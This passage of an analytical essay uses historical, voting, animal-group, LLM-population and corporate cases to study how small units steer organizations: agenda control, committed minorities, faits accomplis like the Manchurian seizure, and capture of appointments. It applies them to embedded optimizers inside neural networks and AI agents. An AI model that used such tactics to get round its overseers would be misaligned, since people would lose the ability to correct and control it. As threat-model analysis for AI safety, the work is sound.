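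The General Staff in Berlin wrote the German army's plans for mobilization and war. In the summer of 1914 it had one main plan, which sent most of the army west through Belgium to defeat France before turning on Russia. Its chief, Helmuth von Moltke, had cancelled the alternative, the Great Eastern Deployment, in 1913. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, the cancellation in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without also fighting France.

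Moltke also told the civilian government that waiting was dangerous. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914), a letter to the chancellor dated July 29, he treated a two-front war as inevitable once Austria and Russia clashed. He argued that Germany's military position was worsening daily because the further its neighbors got with their preparations, the sooner they could finish mobilizing.

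On August 1, a telegram from the German ambassador in London seemed to promise that Britain would keep France out of the war. HistoryNet describes Kaiser Wilhelm II as overjoyed. He told Moltke that they would "simply march the whole of our army to the east". Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions. He said the arrangements had taken a year, and that an army sent east without them would be a disorganized mob with no supplies. In an account reproduced by the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), 11,000 trains were scheduled to pass over specified tracks ten minutes apart. The Kaiser said, "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," referring to the elder Moltke, who had led the Prussian staff to victory over Austria and France.

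The Kaiser gave way on the deployment. Weapons and Warfare, another blog, quotes his telegram to King George V, in which he said that "technical reasons" made it too late to cancel mobilization, but that he would not attack France if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. He also ordered the troops about to enter Luxembourg to halt. He could therefore still stop the plan, at least for an evening, but he had no other plan to replace it. The British offer turned out to be a misunderstanding, and late that night he told Moltke to go ahead.

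After the war, people disputed whether the army could have turned east. General Hermann von Staab, who ran the staff's railway division and would have had to redirect the trains, learned of the conversation only then. In 1925 he published a book of tables and charts to show that the railways could have moved four armies from the west to fight Russia. Staab had his division's reputation to defend, and he had years to work out a timetable that would never be tested. Four armies was also less than the Kaiser had asked for, since seven were deploying in the west. Moltke may well have been right that the whole army could not turn around at once, but he was probably wrong to imply that nothing useful could be done. HistoryNet points out that he did not tell the Kaiser about another plan.

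Moltke had an advantage that the setter model leaves out, because the Kaiser had only his word for what would happen if he refused and did not ask the head of the railways. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know exactly what will follow a refusal. Even if Moltke had been completely frank, the lack of an eastern plan would still have mattered, since a new deployment would have taken time to prepare and the Kaiser wanted one that day.

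France and Russia were allies, so Moltke had good reason to expect to fight both, and he may have cancelled the eastern plan without intending to limit the Kaiser's choices. Whatever his motive, his peacetime decision meant that the option was unavailable when the Kaiser wanted it more than a year later.

### The American nuclear war plan

Until 1960, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command, the Navy and the regional commanders made separate plans for nuclear war, and several of them might aim at the same target. That August, President Eisenhower's defense secretary, Thomas Gates, created a Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff to combine the plans. It had fewer than 300 people, most of them from Strategic Air Command, and worked at that command's headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, under the command's chief, General Thomas Power. By December it had finished the first Single Integrated Operational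 Plan, or SIOP. Carried out in full, the plan would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe.

When officials reviewed the plan that month, General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, reportedly asked what would happen if China were not in the war. Power reportedly answered that the planners could leave China out, but he hoped nobody would think of it, because doing so would wreck the plan.

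General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on the SIOP, the US plan for nuclear war, on September 13, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The declassified text of the briefing lists 14 options. They differed mainly in how many bombers and missiles would be ready to launch, which depended on how much warning there had been, and none was a small attack. Lemnitzer explained that the planners had designed the SIOP to be carried out as a whole, and that it could not be reworked quickly for other circumstances once the order had gone out.

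Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had the staff revise the plan. The next version, in 1962, had five main options and separated attacks on military forces from attacks on cities, but each option was still enormous. Richard Nixon met the same problem when he took office in 1969. In a report to Congress in February 1970, he asked whether a president under nuclear attack should have no choice but to order the mass destruction of enemy civilians. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, pressed the Pentagon for smaller options. Nixon signed a directive requiring them in January 1974, and the revised SIOP took effect in January 1976, more than a year after he left office.

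The delay does not prove that the planners were protecting a plan they preferred. The work was hard, since they had to time thousands of weapons so that one explosion would not destroy the aircraft carrying the next bomb. Many officers also thought that a limited nuclear strike would give up a military advantage without keeping the war limited. The Pentagon and the White House added to the delay by spending years working out what they wanted from the planning staff. Still, for most of that time, a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons on a small scale had no prepared plan for doing so.

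### When the proposer loses control

A planning staff needs someone to approve its plan, unlike a unit that acts without waiting for a decision. Its control over that decision depends first on few other options reaching the person who decides. In the budget example, a rival offering the voters 40 would defeat the setter's 80, because every voter with an ideal below 60 would prefer 40. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sent a memorandum outlining an alternative to the SIOP, a much smaller strike on Soviet nuclear forces that would have used only a fraction of the American bombers.

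The military's own planners would have had to turn Kaysen's outline into routes, timings and orders before bomber crews could fly it. A staff keeps control only if new options take a long time to produce compared with the time available. The Kaiser had only an evening, and Staab's timetable came eleven years later. In Ali and colleagues' voting model, the setter's power also depends on a deadline. They cite earlier studies in which a group that can always reopen the question severely limits what the setter can get.

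Refusing the proposal must also leave the decision-maker worse off. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the default and the setter cannot change it, but a planning staff may have some influence over what happens if its proposal fails. After Moltke cancelled the eastern plan, refusing the western one meant having no complete plan. The SIOP gave its planners much less influence over whether to fight. In the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, Kennedy could leave the plan unused because he could try other things, including negotiation and a naval blockade.

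## Moving a majority that has no view of its own

When a group decides by vote, a small unit can sometimes steer it without a superior's approval. If the unit's members always vote together and most of the others do not care much, the unit may get its way even without private knowledge or control of the agenda.

### A determined bloc among indifferent voters

The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out how large such a bloc has to be. In *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946) and *On the Objective Study of Crowd Behaviour* (1952), he measured how much control a small "resolute group" has over an otherwise indifferent population. *L.S. Penrose's limit theorem* credits him with proposing the first measure of voting power.

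Suppose $n$ indifferent voters each toss a fair coin, while a bloc of $b$ members all vote yes. The proposal passes if more than half of the $n+b$ votes are yes, so the coin-tossers must supply more than

$$\frac{n+b}{2} - b = \frac{n}{2} - \frac{b}{2}$$

of them. On average they supply $n/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$. The bloc therefore wins unless the coin-tossers fall short of their average by $b/2$ or more, which is $b/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. For large $n$ the number of yes votes follows a bell curve, so the bloc wins with probability

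$$P \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a normally distributed quantity comes out no more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

Among 10,000 indifferent voters who each toss a coin, a single determined voter wins 50.4% of the time, a bloc of 100 ($\sqrt{n}$) wins 84% of the time, and a bloc of 200 wins 98% of the time. Such small blocs can usually win because the coin tosses mostly cancel out. The share a bloc needs shrinks as the population grows. Among a million coin-tossers, 1,000 members, or a tenth of one percent, are enough to win 84% of the time.

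These results change greatly if the other voters have even a slight view of their own. If each of them votes no with probability 52% instead of 50%, the bloc's chance of winning becomes approximately $\Phi\big((b - 0.04n)/\sqrt{n}\big)$.

| Size of bloc | Wins if 10,000 others toss fair coins | Wins if they lean 52 to 48 against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Almost never |
| 100 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% |
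| 400 | Almost always | 50% |
| 500 | Almost always | 84% |

The bloc now needs 400 members for even odds. A larger population also no longer helps it, because the margin it has to overcome grows in proportion to $n$. Among a million voters who lean 52 to 48 against it, a bloc needs 40,000 members for even odds.

A small bloc can steer a vote when the other voters choose independently, but not when they share a bias, even a temporary one. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* (Kirsch, 2006) points out that Penrose's rule for allocating votes among states of different sizes assumes that citizens vote independently, and examines cases in which they do not. Suppose that a common mood, such as one set by the morning's news, gives every voter the same chance of voting yes, and that this chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55% in each vote. The population has no bias over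 many votes, yet a bloc of 100 among 10,000 wins only 55% of the time, and it would need about 680 members to win 84% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to the weighted sum inside a neuron. If 10,000 equally weighted inputs were each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, another 100 that always agreed with one another would usually determine the sign of the sum. But training adjusts the weights so that the inputs carry information about the right answer, and on familiar examples many of them will probably push the sum in the same direction. An embedded optimizer with a weak signal would have a better chance of changing the network's output on unfamiliar examples, where the heuristics may conflict or barely respond, if later layers did not compensate for that signal.

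### Leading without being recognized

Unlike Penrose's voters, who ignore one another, each member of a flock or crowd reacts to its neighbors, so a few members can influence others they never meet. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated groups in which a few members know where to go and no member can tell which ones they are.

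Each member $i$ has a position $c_i$ and a direction of travel $v_i$. At every step it first checks whether anyone is too close. If so, it turns away from them:

$$d_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{c_j - c_i}{|c_j - c_i|}.$$

Each term in the sum is an arrow of length one pointing toward a neighbor $j$ who is too close, and the minus sign reverses it. If nobody is too close, the member considers everyone within a wider range. It moves toward them and also lines up with them:

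$$d_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{c_j - c_i}{|c_j - c_i|} + \sum_{j} \frac{v_j}{|v_j|}.$$

The simulation then rescales $d_i$ to length one, written $\hat d_i$. An uninformed member follows this direction, apart from a small random error and a limit on how fast it can turn. An informed member also has a preferred direction $g$, to which it gives a weight $\omega$:

$$d_i' = \frac{\hat d_i + \omega g}{|\hat d_i + \omega g|}.$$

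If $\omega$ is 0, the informed member behaves like everyone else, and if $\omega$ is 1, it gives its goal and its neighbors equal weight. If following its neighbors alone would take it north, its goal is east, and $\omega$ is one half, it heads about 27 degrees east of north. Neighbors who line up with it also turn slightly east, and so do their neighbors.

Couzin and colleagues found that a group's accuracy rises steeply with the proportion of informed members and then levels off. A larger group needs a smaller proportion of informed members to reach the same accuracy. The researchers cite honeybee swarms, in which about 5% of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest.

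They showed the effect of group size by simulation and did not derive it, but Penrose's reasoning suggests an explanation. Suppose each member's direction is an arrow of length 1. If $N$ members face in random directions, their arrows mostly cancel, and the sum is only about $\sqrt{N}$ long. Informed members' arrows all point the same way, so the length of their sum equals the number of informed members. Matching the random sum therefore takes about 10 informed members in a group of 100, or 10%, but about 100 in a group of 10,000, or 1%. The parallel is loose because the simulated animals copy one another, so their directions do not stay independent.

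Pushing harder (a higher $\omega$) does not always help informed members steer the group. In simulated groups of 50, changing $\omega$ mattered little when there was only one informed member, or when there were ten or more. With five, a higher $\omega$ made the group much more accurate but also more likely to break apart. An informed member that pays too little attention to its neighbors leaves them behind and can no longer influence them once they are out of range, so a unit that steers in this way has to move slowly enough for the others to follow.

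### Crowds that may not speak

Dyer, Ioannou and colleagues tested these predictions on people in *Consensus decision making in human crowds* (2008). Groups of eight started near the center of a circle ten meters wide, with the numbers 1 to 16 around its edge. The researchers used slips of paper to tell most members to stay with the group, and one or two to go to a particular number without leaving the group. Nobody was allowed to talk or gesture.

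One informed person was enough to bring a group close to the target, and adding a second did not significantly improve the group's accuracy. The participants had some cues that the simulated animals lacked. Informed people often glanced over their shoulders at the group, and some walked backwards toward the target while facing the others.

In *Leadership, consensus decision making and collective behaviour in humans*, Dyer, Johansson and colleagues (2009) tested groups of ten and a crowd of 200. Wu and Sun (2014) summarize the results for the crowd in *Computer Simulation of Leadership, Consensus Decision Making and Collective Behaviour in Humans*.

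| Informed people among 200 | Share of the crowd that reached the target | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | 5% | 222 seconds |
| 10 (5%) | 89% | 250 seconds |
| 20 (10%) | 100% | 75 seconds |

Dyer and colleagues had only one crowd of this size and treated the result as anecdotal. Wu and Sun then simulated the experiment and also found high accuracy once about a tenth of the crowd was informed. The simulation provides limited support because its simulated people followed rules much like those of the animal models.

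Where the informed people start also matters. In the groups of ten, the median time to reach the edge was about 14 seconds when one informed person started in the middle and another on the outside, and about 24 seconds when both started on the outside.

Later experiments examined how informed people lead. In *Leadership in Moving Human Groups* (2014), players moved figures around a virtual field and could communicate only through their movements. Two informed players could draw the others to their goal by moving together, but in the eight games in which they did not head for it, nobody else reached it. *Best-of-n decision making by human groups* (2026) reports that groups with an informed minority chose the best option more often and agreed sooner. The informed people were more independent of the rest and more willing to move away from the middle of the group.

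### When a second group wants something else

In another experiment, Dyer and colleagues secretly gave opposite targets to members of the same eight-person group. When three people had one target and two had the other, the group followed the three in 15 of 20 trials. With four against two, it followed the four in 10 of 12. The remaining members did not know that the targets conflicted or which side was larger.

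Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues, in *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (2011), asked whether a smaller side could win by being more stubborn. In their simulations, six members preferred one target and five preferred another. When both sides weighted their preferences at 0.3, the group usually went with the six. As the weight of the five's preference rose to about 0.4, the group began to go with the five instead. But when the researchers added members with no preference, the group tended to go with the six again.

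An uninformed member joins whichever side seems more numerous nearby, largely regardless of how stubborn that side is. Five stubborn members may outlast six flexible ones, but they have more trouble when the six keep gaining followers. Adding uninformed members therefore helps the more numerous side up to a point, after which the effect slowly fades because random movement eventually overwhelms both sides.

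The researchers found the same pattern in golden shiners, a schooling fish with a natural liking for yellow. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one. Without untrained fish, the yellow group usually determined where the school went. As the researchers added five and then ten untrained fish, the blue group increasingly regained control. When they instead trained the larger group to go to yellow, it won 72% of the trials, and adding untrained fish had no significant effect.

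Uninformed members make a small minority powerful in the 2005 paper and take power away from one in the 2011 paper because only the second minority has opponents. In the main 2005 result, the informed members are a minority of the group, but they all want the same thing and nobody else has a goal. In 2011, the minority faces a larger group with a different goal. The uninformed members behave in much the same way in both cases, strengthening whichever side has more informed members. The 2005 paper also includes a version with two rival groups of equal conviction, in which six members tend to prevail over five in a group of 100 when their goals are far enough apart.

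In a simplified version of the 2011 model, some minorities are exceptions because they are so determined, or so close in size to the majority, that no number of uninformed members can take control from them. But in general, a planning staff of ten in a company of a thousand clerks may have less to fear from the clerks than from a sales department of twenty with its own plans.

### Persistence where attention is scarce

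Everyone in a crowd is present at once, but in most organizations people come and go. Michael Cohen and James March studied American college presidents in *Leadership and Ambiguity* (1974) and described colleges as "organized anarchies". The colleges' goals are unclear, nobody fully understands how they produce their results, and different people take part in a decision from one meeting to the next. Most of the time, most people in a college care little about most of the issues it faces.

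Cohen and March drew advice from this for anyone who wants to change such an organization. They suggest spending time on it, because a member who does the reading for a committee becomes its main source of information, and a member who attends every meeting will be there when something important comes up. They also suggest persisting, since a proposal that fails today may pass later when other people are in the room. Finally, they suggest overloading the system with proposals, because opponents will not have time to fight all of them.

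Suppose a proposal has a one-in-five chance at each meeting, depending on who happens to attend. If its supporters bring it to ten meetings, and each turnout is independent of the last, it will pass at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. If most members share an objection and the chance at each meeting is only 1%, ten attempts succeed about 10% of the time. Persistence, like Penrose's bloc, is therefore much less effective when most members share an objection. It also works only if the decision is hard to reverse or the opponents are less persistent than the supporters. Cohen and March based their advice on interviews and observation of colleges, and did not test it by experiment.

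### Overturning a convention

Sometimes the members of a majority have no view on which option is better but a strong interest in matching everyone else. Drivers may not care which side of the road their country uses, but none of them wants to be the first to switch. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many determined people it takes to change such a convention.

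The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it at the same time, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants knew only their own and their partners' choices, yet each group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and always typed a different name.

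In the five groups where these people made up less than 25% of the total, they failed, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted the new name, with final adoption between 72% and 100%. In one pair of trials, adding a single person turned failure into success.

The researchers had predicted a threshold near this level from a model in which people choose whatever name would have served them best in their recent encounters. Suppose each person considers their last 12 encounters. If 15% of the group always use the new name and the rest use the old one, there is about a 0.07% chance at a given moment that most of a person's last 12 partners used the new name. If 25% always use it, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly 20 times as high. Each person who switches makes the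 new name more common for everyone else, so above the threshold the conversions build on one another. Below it, converts keep switching back before enough others join them.

So a minority again depends on chance, this time in the small samples people use to judge what is normal. In the model, a longer memory makes the convention harder to overturn, but the minority needed to overturn it stays well below half the population even when people remember more than 100 encounters.

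Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to apply universally. Participants in the experiment had only a financial reason to keep the old name, whereas people often have emotional reasons to keep a real convention. When the researchers gave their simulated people a bias toward the established name, the threshold rose only slightly. But a quarter of an organization is a large unit, and a planning staff that made up a tenth of its company would have been too small to change the name in this experiment.

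### Committed minorities among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar game with large language models. In most of their tipping experiments, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each copy chose one of two letters and could see a record of its last five encounters. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers did not tell the copies that they belonged to a larger population. Once every copy's record showed only successful use of one letter, the researchers introduced agents that always chose the other.

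The share of committed agents needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. All four models are now out of date, but the reason for the wide range is relevant to any population of identical agents. Each population was more likely to settle on one letter, the "strong" one, than on the other, "weak" one, and overturning the strong letter took more committed agents. In populations of Meta's Llama 3.1, the weak letter was so unstable that the agents abandoned it even without a committed minority.

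Tests of a single agent could miss this bias. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose Q 49% of the time and M 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The bias emerged once the agents had a history. After two rounds in which it played M and then Q and failed to match both times, an agent chose M 85% of the time. When it had played Q and then M instead, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Because the agents were copies of the same model, they all shared this slight asymmetry, and repeated interaction amplified it. Although each agent looks like one of Penrose's coin-tossers when tested alone, such a population is more like his voters who lean 52 to 48.

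*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models an emerging but still unreliable method, because the agents can behave inconsistently and with bias. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses the models as stand-ins for people. It matters less here, because Flint Ashery and colleagues studied AI agents themselves, and the biases are part of what they found.

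*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, extends the work using four smaller models and a mathematical approximation for very large populations. The share of committed agents needed to change a convention varies with group size at first, then settles at a fixed value as the group grows. In Penrose's result, the share keeps shrinking because the indifferent voters cancel one another out however many there are. Agents who already share a convention all resist changing it, so their influence does not cancel out.

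The share of committed agents needed to move a population depends heavily on the two conventions involved. In populations of agents running one DeepSeek model, a committed 3% could move the rest from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. For another pair of words, the population switched in one direction by itself, and no committed group of any size could move it in the other direction.

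In these experiments any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) drops that assumption and measures how much the committed agents' position in a network matters by placing them among its best-connected members, among its least connected, or at random.

Flint and colleagues also found that a minority too small to replace one convention with another directly can sometimes do it in two steps, by moving the population first to a third convention and then to the one it wants. A chain of majority votes can similarly lead a committee to an outcome it would have rejected at the start. In some cases this allowed a change that no committed group could have brought about directly. But fewer than 10% of the two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct one.

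A committed agent that only repeats one word is not an optimizer. Finding a route through a third convention does require a search, which the researchers did in these experiments by measuring the threshold for every pair of words and comparing the possible routes. A minority that wanted to use such a route would need someone to do the same search, and its members would have to switch to promoting a different word partway through.

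## Acting first: divisions that commit the whole

A unit that can act on the outside world may not need votes or approval to steer the organization. It can change the situation that everyone else's routines respond to, and leave the leadership to decide what to do about it. Diplomats call this a fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact".

Suppose a branch manager signs a ten-year lease on a larger building without asking head office. The penalty for leaving early makes the decision expensive to reverse. The accounts department pays the deposit because it does so for every signed lease, and the personnel department starts hiring to fill the desks. By the time the board meets, cancelling the lease would mean paying the penalty and dismissing the new staff, so the board approves it. Neither department had to agree with the manager or know that the board hadn't yet approved the lease.

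A planning staff can exploit a bad default, as the agency in Romer and Rosenthal's model does. The branch manager creates one.

*Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of how great powers have gained territory, describes the same process on the edges of empires. Someone on the frontier seizes land without permission, and leaders in the capital must then decide whether to keep it. The seizure itself makes them more likely to keep it, because their side has already spent what the conquest required, the public and political elites rally to the people who carried it out, and giving the land back would now look like a national humiliation.

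### The same choice, before and after

Suppose a province is worth 6 to a government. Taking it would mean losing 5 in lives and money, and holding it would bring foreign retaliation with an expected loss of 4. A general who asks for permission is proposing a net loss of 3, so the government refuses.

If the general takes the province first, the 5 is lost whatever the government does next. Withdrawing would avoid the retaliation, but the government would lose 3 because voters and the army would punish it for withdrawing.

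| | If the general asks first | If the general has already acted |
|---|---|---|
| Take or keep the province | 6 − 5 − 4 = −3 | 6 − 5 − 4 = −3 |
| Refuse or withdraw | 0 | −5 − 3 = −8 |

The government now does best to ratify, although its opinion of the province has not changed. More generally, let $v$ be the value of the province, $c$ the cost of taking it, $r$ the expected cost of retaliation and $p$ the political cost of withdrawing. The government would approve the venture in advance only if

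$$r < v - c,$$

but it will ratify the result as long as

$$r < v + p .$$

With these figures, the first limit is 1 and the second is 9. If the expected loss from retaliation is between them, the general gets the province only by acting without asking first.

The government would gain from a believable promise to reverse any such act, because the general would then have no reason to try. But once the province has fallen, keeping the promise leaves the government 5 worse off than breaking it. Keeping it may still be worthwhile if ratifying one seizure encourages others. If each further seizure would also leave the government 3 worse off, and reversing the first would prevent them, the prospect of two more would justify withdrawing.

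### The seizure of Manchuria

In 1931 Japan controlled the South Manchuria Railway in northeastern China and guarded it with a garrison called the Kwantung Army. Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro and Foreign Minister Shidehara Kijuro wanted to settle disputes with China by negotiation. But two of the garrison's staff officers, Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji and Colonel Itagaki Seishiro, wanted to occupy the whole region.

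*Inadvertent Expansion* puts the Kwantung Army at 10,400 men, facing about 250,000 under the Chinese ruler of Manchuria, Zhang Xueliang. The Japanese army had 17 divisions. A telegram in the U.S. State Department's records gives the peacetime strength of a division as 8,432 men, so the divisions alone would have had about 143,000. The Kwantung Army was therefore at most about 7% of the Japanese army.

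Officers of the same garrison had tried and failed to start a war in 1928, when they killed Zhang's father, then the ruler of Manchuria, by blowing up his train. According to IMTFE's *Japanese Aggression Against China*, part of the Tokyo tribunal's judgment of Japan's wartime leaders, the plotters also tried to have the entire Kwantung Army called out. A staff officer blocked the order, apparently because he didn't understand its purpose.

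From 1929 Ishiwara and Itagaki prepared a series of operational plans, each of which would trigger the next, so that the process would be hard to stop once begun. They needed only a crisis to start it, and in 1931 Ishiwara wrote that the army could create one "with a plot and force the nation to go along".

On the night of September 18, a Kwantung Army lieutenant set off an explosive charge on the railway just north of Mukden. By the Japanese account, it did so little damage that the next train passed over the spot and arrived on time. The conspirators blamed Chinese soldiers, and within about an hour Japanese troops were attacking the Chinese barracks nearby. Zhang had ordered his men not to fight back. The garrison numbered in the thousands, but only two of the attackers were killed and 22 wounded.

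The Kwantung Army's commander, General Honjo, heard about the fighting from a news agency at around 11 p.m. He ordered his forces to follow existing operational plans, and they were soon in action along some 400 miles of railway. Itagaki later testified that these plans were meant for responding to a Chinese attack. An officer who believed that one had occurred could carry them out without knowing about the plot. When a Japanese consular official urged Itagaki to negotiate, Itagaki asked whether the consulate intended to interfere with the right of military command, the principle that kept civilians out of army operations.

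The cabinet met the next morning and decided that the fighting must not spread. By then the Kwantung Army had asked the Japanese army in Korea for reinforcements. The Kwantung Army strengthened its case by advancing to Jilin, a city well away from the railway, and then pointing out that this had left its defenses in southern Manchuria too thin.

The Korean garrison could not legally cross the border without the emperor's sanction, and the cabinet refused to approve the move. But *Japan-China Joint History Research Report* (Kitaoka, Kawashima and colleagues, 2011) explains that the staffs of the two armies had agreed on it beforehand. On September 21 a brigade of 4,000 men crossed into Manchuria. The cabinet agreed the next day to pay for the move, and the emperor sanctioned it later. Crossing without prior sanction would ordinarily have led to a court-martial.

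The day after the invasion began, Wakatsuki asked a court official, "How can his majesty's military act without his sanction?" He later described how the war minister, General Minami Jiro, would show him a line on a map and say the army would not cross it. Almost every day the army crossed it, and Minami assured him that this advance was the last.

Over the following months, events gave the government less reason to withdraw. The cabinet had feared resistance from Zhang's army, Soviet intervention and economic sanctions, but Zhang's troops mostly gave way, the Soviet Union stayed out, and the other powers reacted mildly. Withdrawal also became more dangerous at home, because the press and public supported the army and a group of officers planned a coup for October that included killing Wakatsuki and Shidehara.

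Wakatsuki's cabinet fell in December, and his party lost 127 seats in the election of February 1932. The new prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, still had to fund the campaign in Manchuria. In *Issuance of a public bond for paying expanses of Manchuria Incident*, Inukai (1932) asked the emperor to approve borrowing of up to 20.91 million yen. The Kwantung Army's puppet state, Manchukuo, began on March 1. Ishiwara and Itagaki were both later promoted.

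### How far the planners acted alone

Many of their superiors wanted something similar. Several months before the explosion, according to Kitaoka and colleagues, section chiefs in the army ministry and the General Staff had agreed to use force against any serious violation of Japan's interests in Manchuria. They wanted about a year to prepare opinion at home and abroad. When the Kwantung Army moved early, they felt they had to support it.

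The Tokyo tribunal concluded that some officers in the capital had helped to plan the attack, and it named General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu of the General Staff as the plot's leader in Japan. When rumors of a plot reached the cabinet, Minami sent Tatekawa to stop it. An ally in Tokyo warned Itagaki by telegram, and the conspirators moved the operation up from September 27 to the day Tatekawa was due to arrive. Itagaki dined with him that evening and suggested they leave business until morning. Tatekawa later told a friend that he had not wanted to interfere, and that he had listened to the firing before going to sleep.

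Minami's role is less clear. After Japan's surrender he admitted he had favored the Kwantung Army's action, and the tribunal held he had shielded it from the cabinet. *Inadvertent Expansion* describes him as sympathetic but worried about discipline, and says he passed on the cabinet's orders to contain the fighting because he felt bound by the emperor's wishes.

So the two staff officers changed when the army acted and how far it went, but they did not force an unwilling army into war. Even the more radical officers in the high command disliked seizing all of Manchuria, and most mid-level hawks hoped only to replace Zhang with someone friendlier to Japan. Ishiwara and his allies compromised too, settling for a nominally independent state instead of annexation.

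They also had reason to expect they would get away with it. After the murder of Zhang's father, the prime minister had tried to court-martial those responsible, but the army resisted and his cabinet fell the following year. *Culture of Disobedience* (Orbach, 2015) traces defiance in the Japanese army back to the 1860s and argues that the problem grew worse each time the government failed to deal with it. In a letter of February 1932, three months before a group of young officers killed him, Inukai wrote that he feared officers would make a habit of acting on their own if their superiors always approved afterward.

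### AIG Financial Products

A unit can commit a whole organization without wanting to direct it. American International Group (AIG), an insurer with a trillion dollars of assets, had 116,000 employees, of whom 377, or about 0.3%, worked in its Financial Products unit, according to *The Demise of AIG*. The unit's former head testified that it had more than 400 people at its peak, with offices in five countries (Cassano, 2010, *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*).

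The unit sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a borrower defaults. The *Hank Greenberg Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which gives a former AIG chief executive's side of the story, describes an early version. Regulators required banks to hold capital against credit lines that customers had not yet used. For a fee lower than the cost of that capital, the unit took on about 90% of the risk. It would have to pay only if losses exceeded the other 10%, which it thought extremely unlikely. The unit later sold similar protection on securities backed by American home loans.

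AIG guaranteed the unit's obligations, so each contract the unit signed also committed the parent. Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over collateral, meaning cash or securities held as a deposit, well before any default. A fall in the market value of the insured assets or a cut in AIG's own credit rating could trigger a demand for collateral.

In August 2008, according to the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), an official reviewing AIG's position noted that the swaps had lost billions of dollars in market value and that AIG had already posted billions in collateral. The official also noted that a lower rating would allow the unit's customers to demand more, and that AIG had little standby credit to meet such demands. The rating agencies were threatening a downgrade unless AIG dealt with these problems. Customers enforcing their contracts and analysts applying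 their usual criteria could thus exhaust AIG's cash without anyone intending to bring it down. AIG's leaders could refuse to pay only by defaulting, which would have been worse for the company than paying while it had the money. The government rescued AIG in September, and the company lost $99.3 billion that year, according to McDonald and Paulson.

The unit wanted fees, and its head, Cassano, did not think he was putting the company at risk. The Lowy Institute quotes him in August 2007 saying he could not imagine any realistic scenario of "losing one dollar in any of those transactions". The swaps gave a few hundred people enormous power over AIG's future, but they did not use it to steer the company in a direction they had chosen.

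AIG may have known what its derivatives unit was doing. The Independent's *Collapse of AIG wasn't my fault, says its former derivatives boss* reports Cassano's claim that AIG's own risk managers had fully vetted the unit's decisions. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the FCIC also blamed poor risk management at AIG. According to Insurance Journal's (2011) summary, the FCIC found that deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing the swaps and that AIG had chosen a weak federal regulator instead.

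A program that lent out securities was a second large source of AIG's losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG*. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reports that Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the FCIC, argued that the commission had found no evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly to the wider crisis. Even if he was right, the swaps could still have done great damage to AIG.

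### When an act binds the whole

The unit must be able to act on the outside world before anyone stops it. *Inadvertent Expansion* finds that great powers' territorial gains since 1816 were more likely to have begun without authorization in places with no telegraph connection. Tokyo had a telegraph connection to Manchuria and several weeks of warnings, but its main source of news from there was the Kwantung Army. A part of a neural network cannot act on the world directly, though an AI agent's outputs can change its later inputs.

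The unit's acts must also count as acts of the whole organization. AIG's guarantee gave Financial Products' customers a claim on the entire company. Without it, AIG might have let the unit go bankrupt and lost little more than it had put in.

Finally, reversing the act must be worse for the leadership than accepting it. In September 1919 the Italian writer Gabriele D'Annunzio led disaffected soldiers into the Adriatic port of Fiume, against orders from Rome. Many Italians were delighted, and the government risked serious trouble at home if it gave the city up. But Britain, France and the United States refused to accept the seizure, and in November 1920 Italy signed a treaty that made Fiume an independent state. In terms of the earlier example, the expected harm from retaliation outweighed the value of the city and the political damage from withdrawal combined.

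## Controlling appointments and allies: factions and capture

A unit can settle one decision with a fait accompli, but controlling appointments also gives it influence over its appointees' later decisions, including whom they appoint. It can start with a single office, as long as the holder of that office appoints people to others.

### From one post to a whole board

Suppose a board has 20 members who serve five-year terms, and four of the terms end each year. A faction wins the office that fills the vacancies and appoints only its supporters. It has a majority in the third year and every seat in the fifth, without dismissing or persuading any member.

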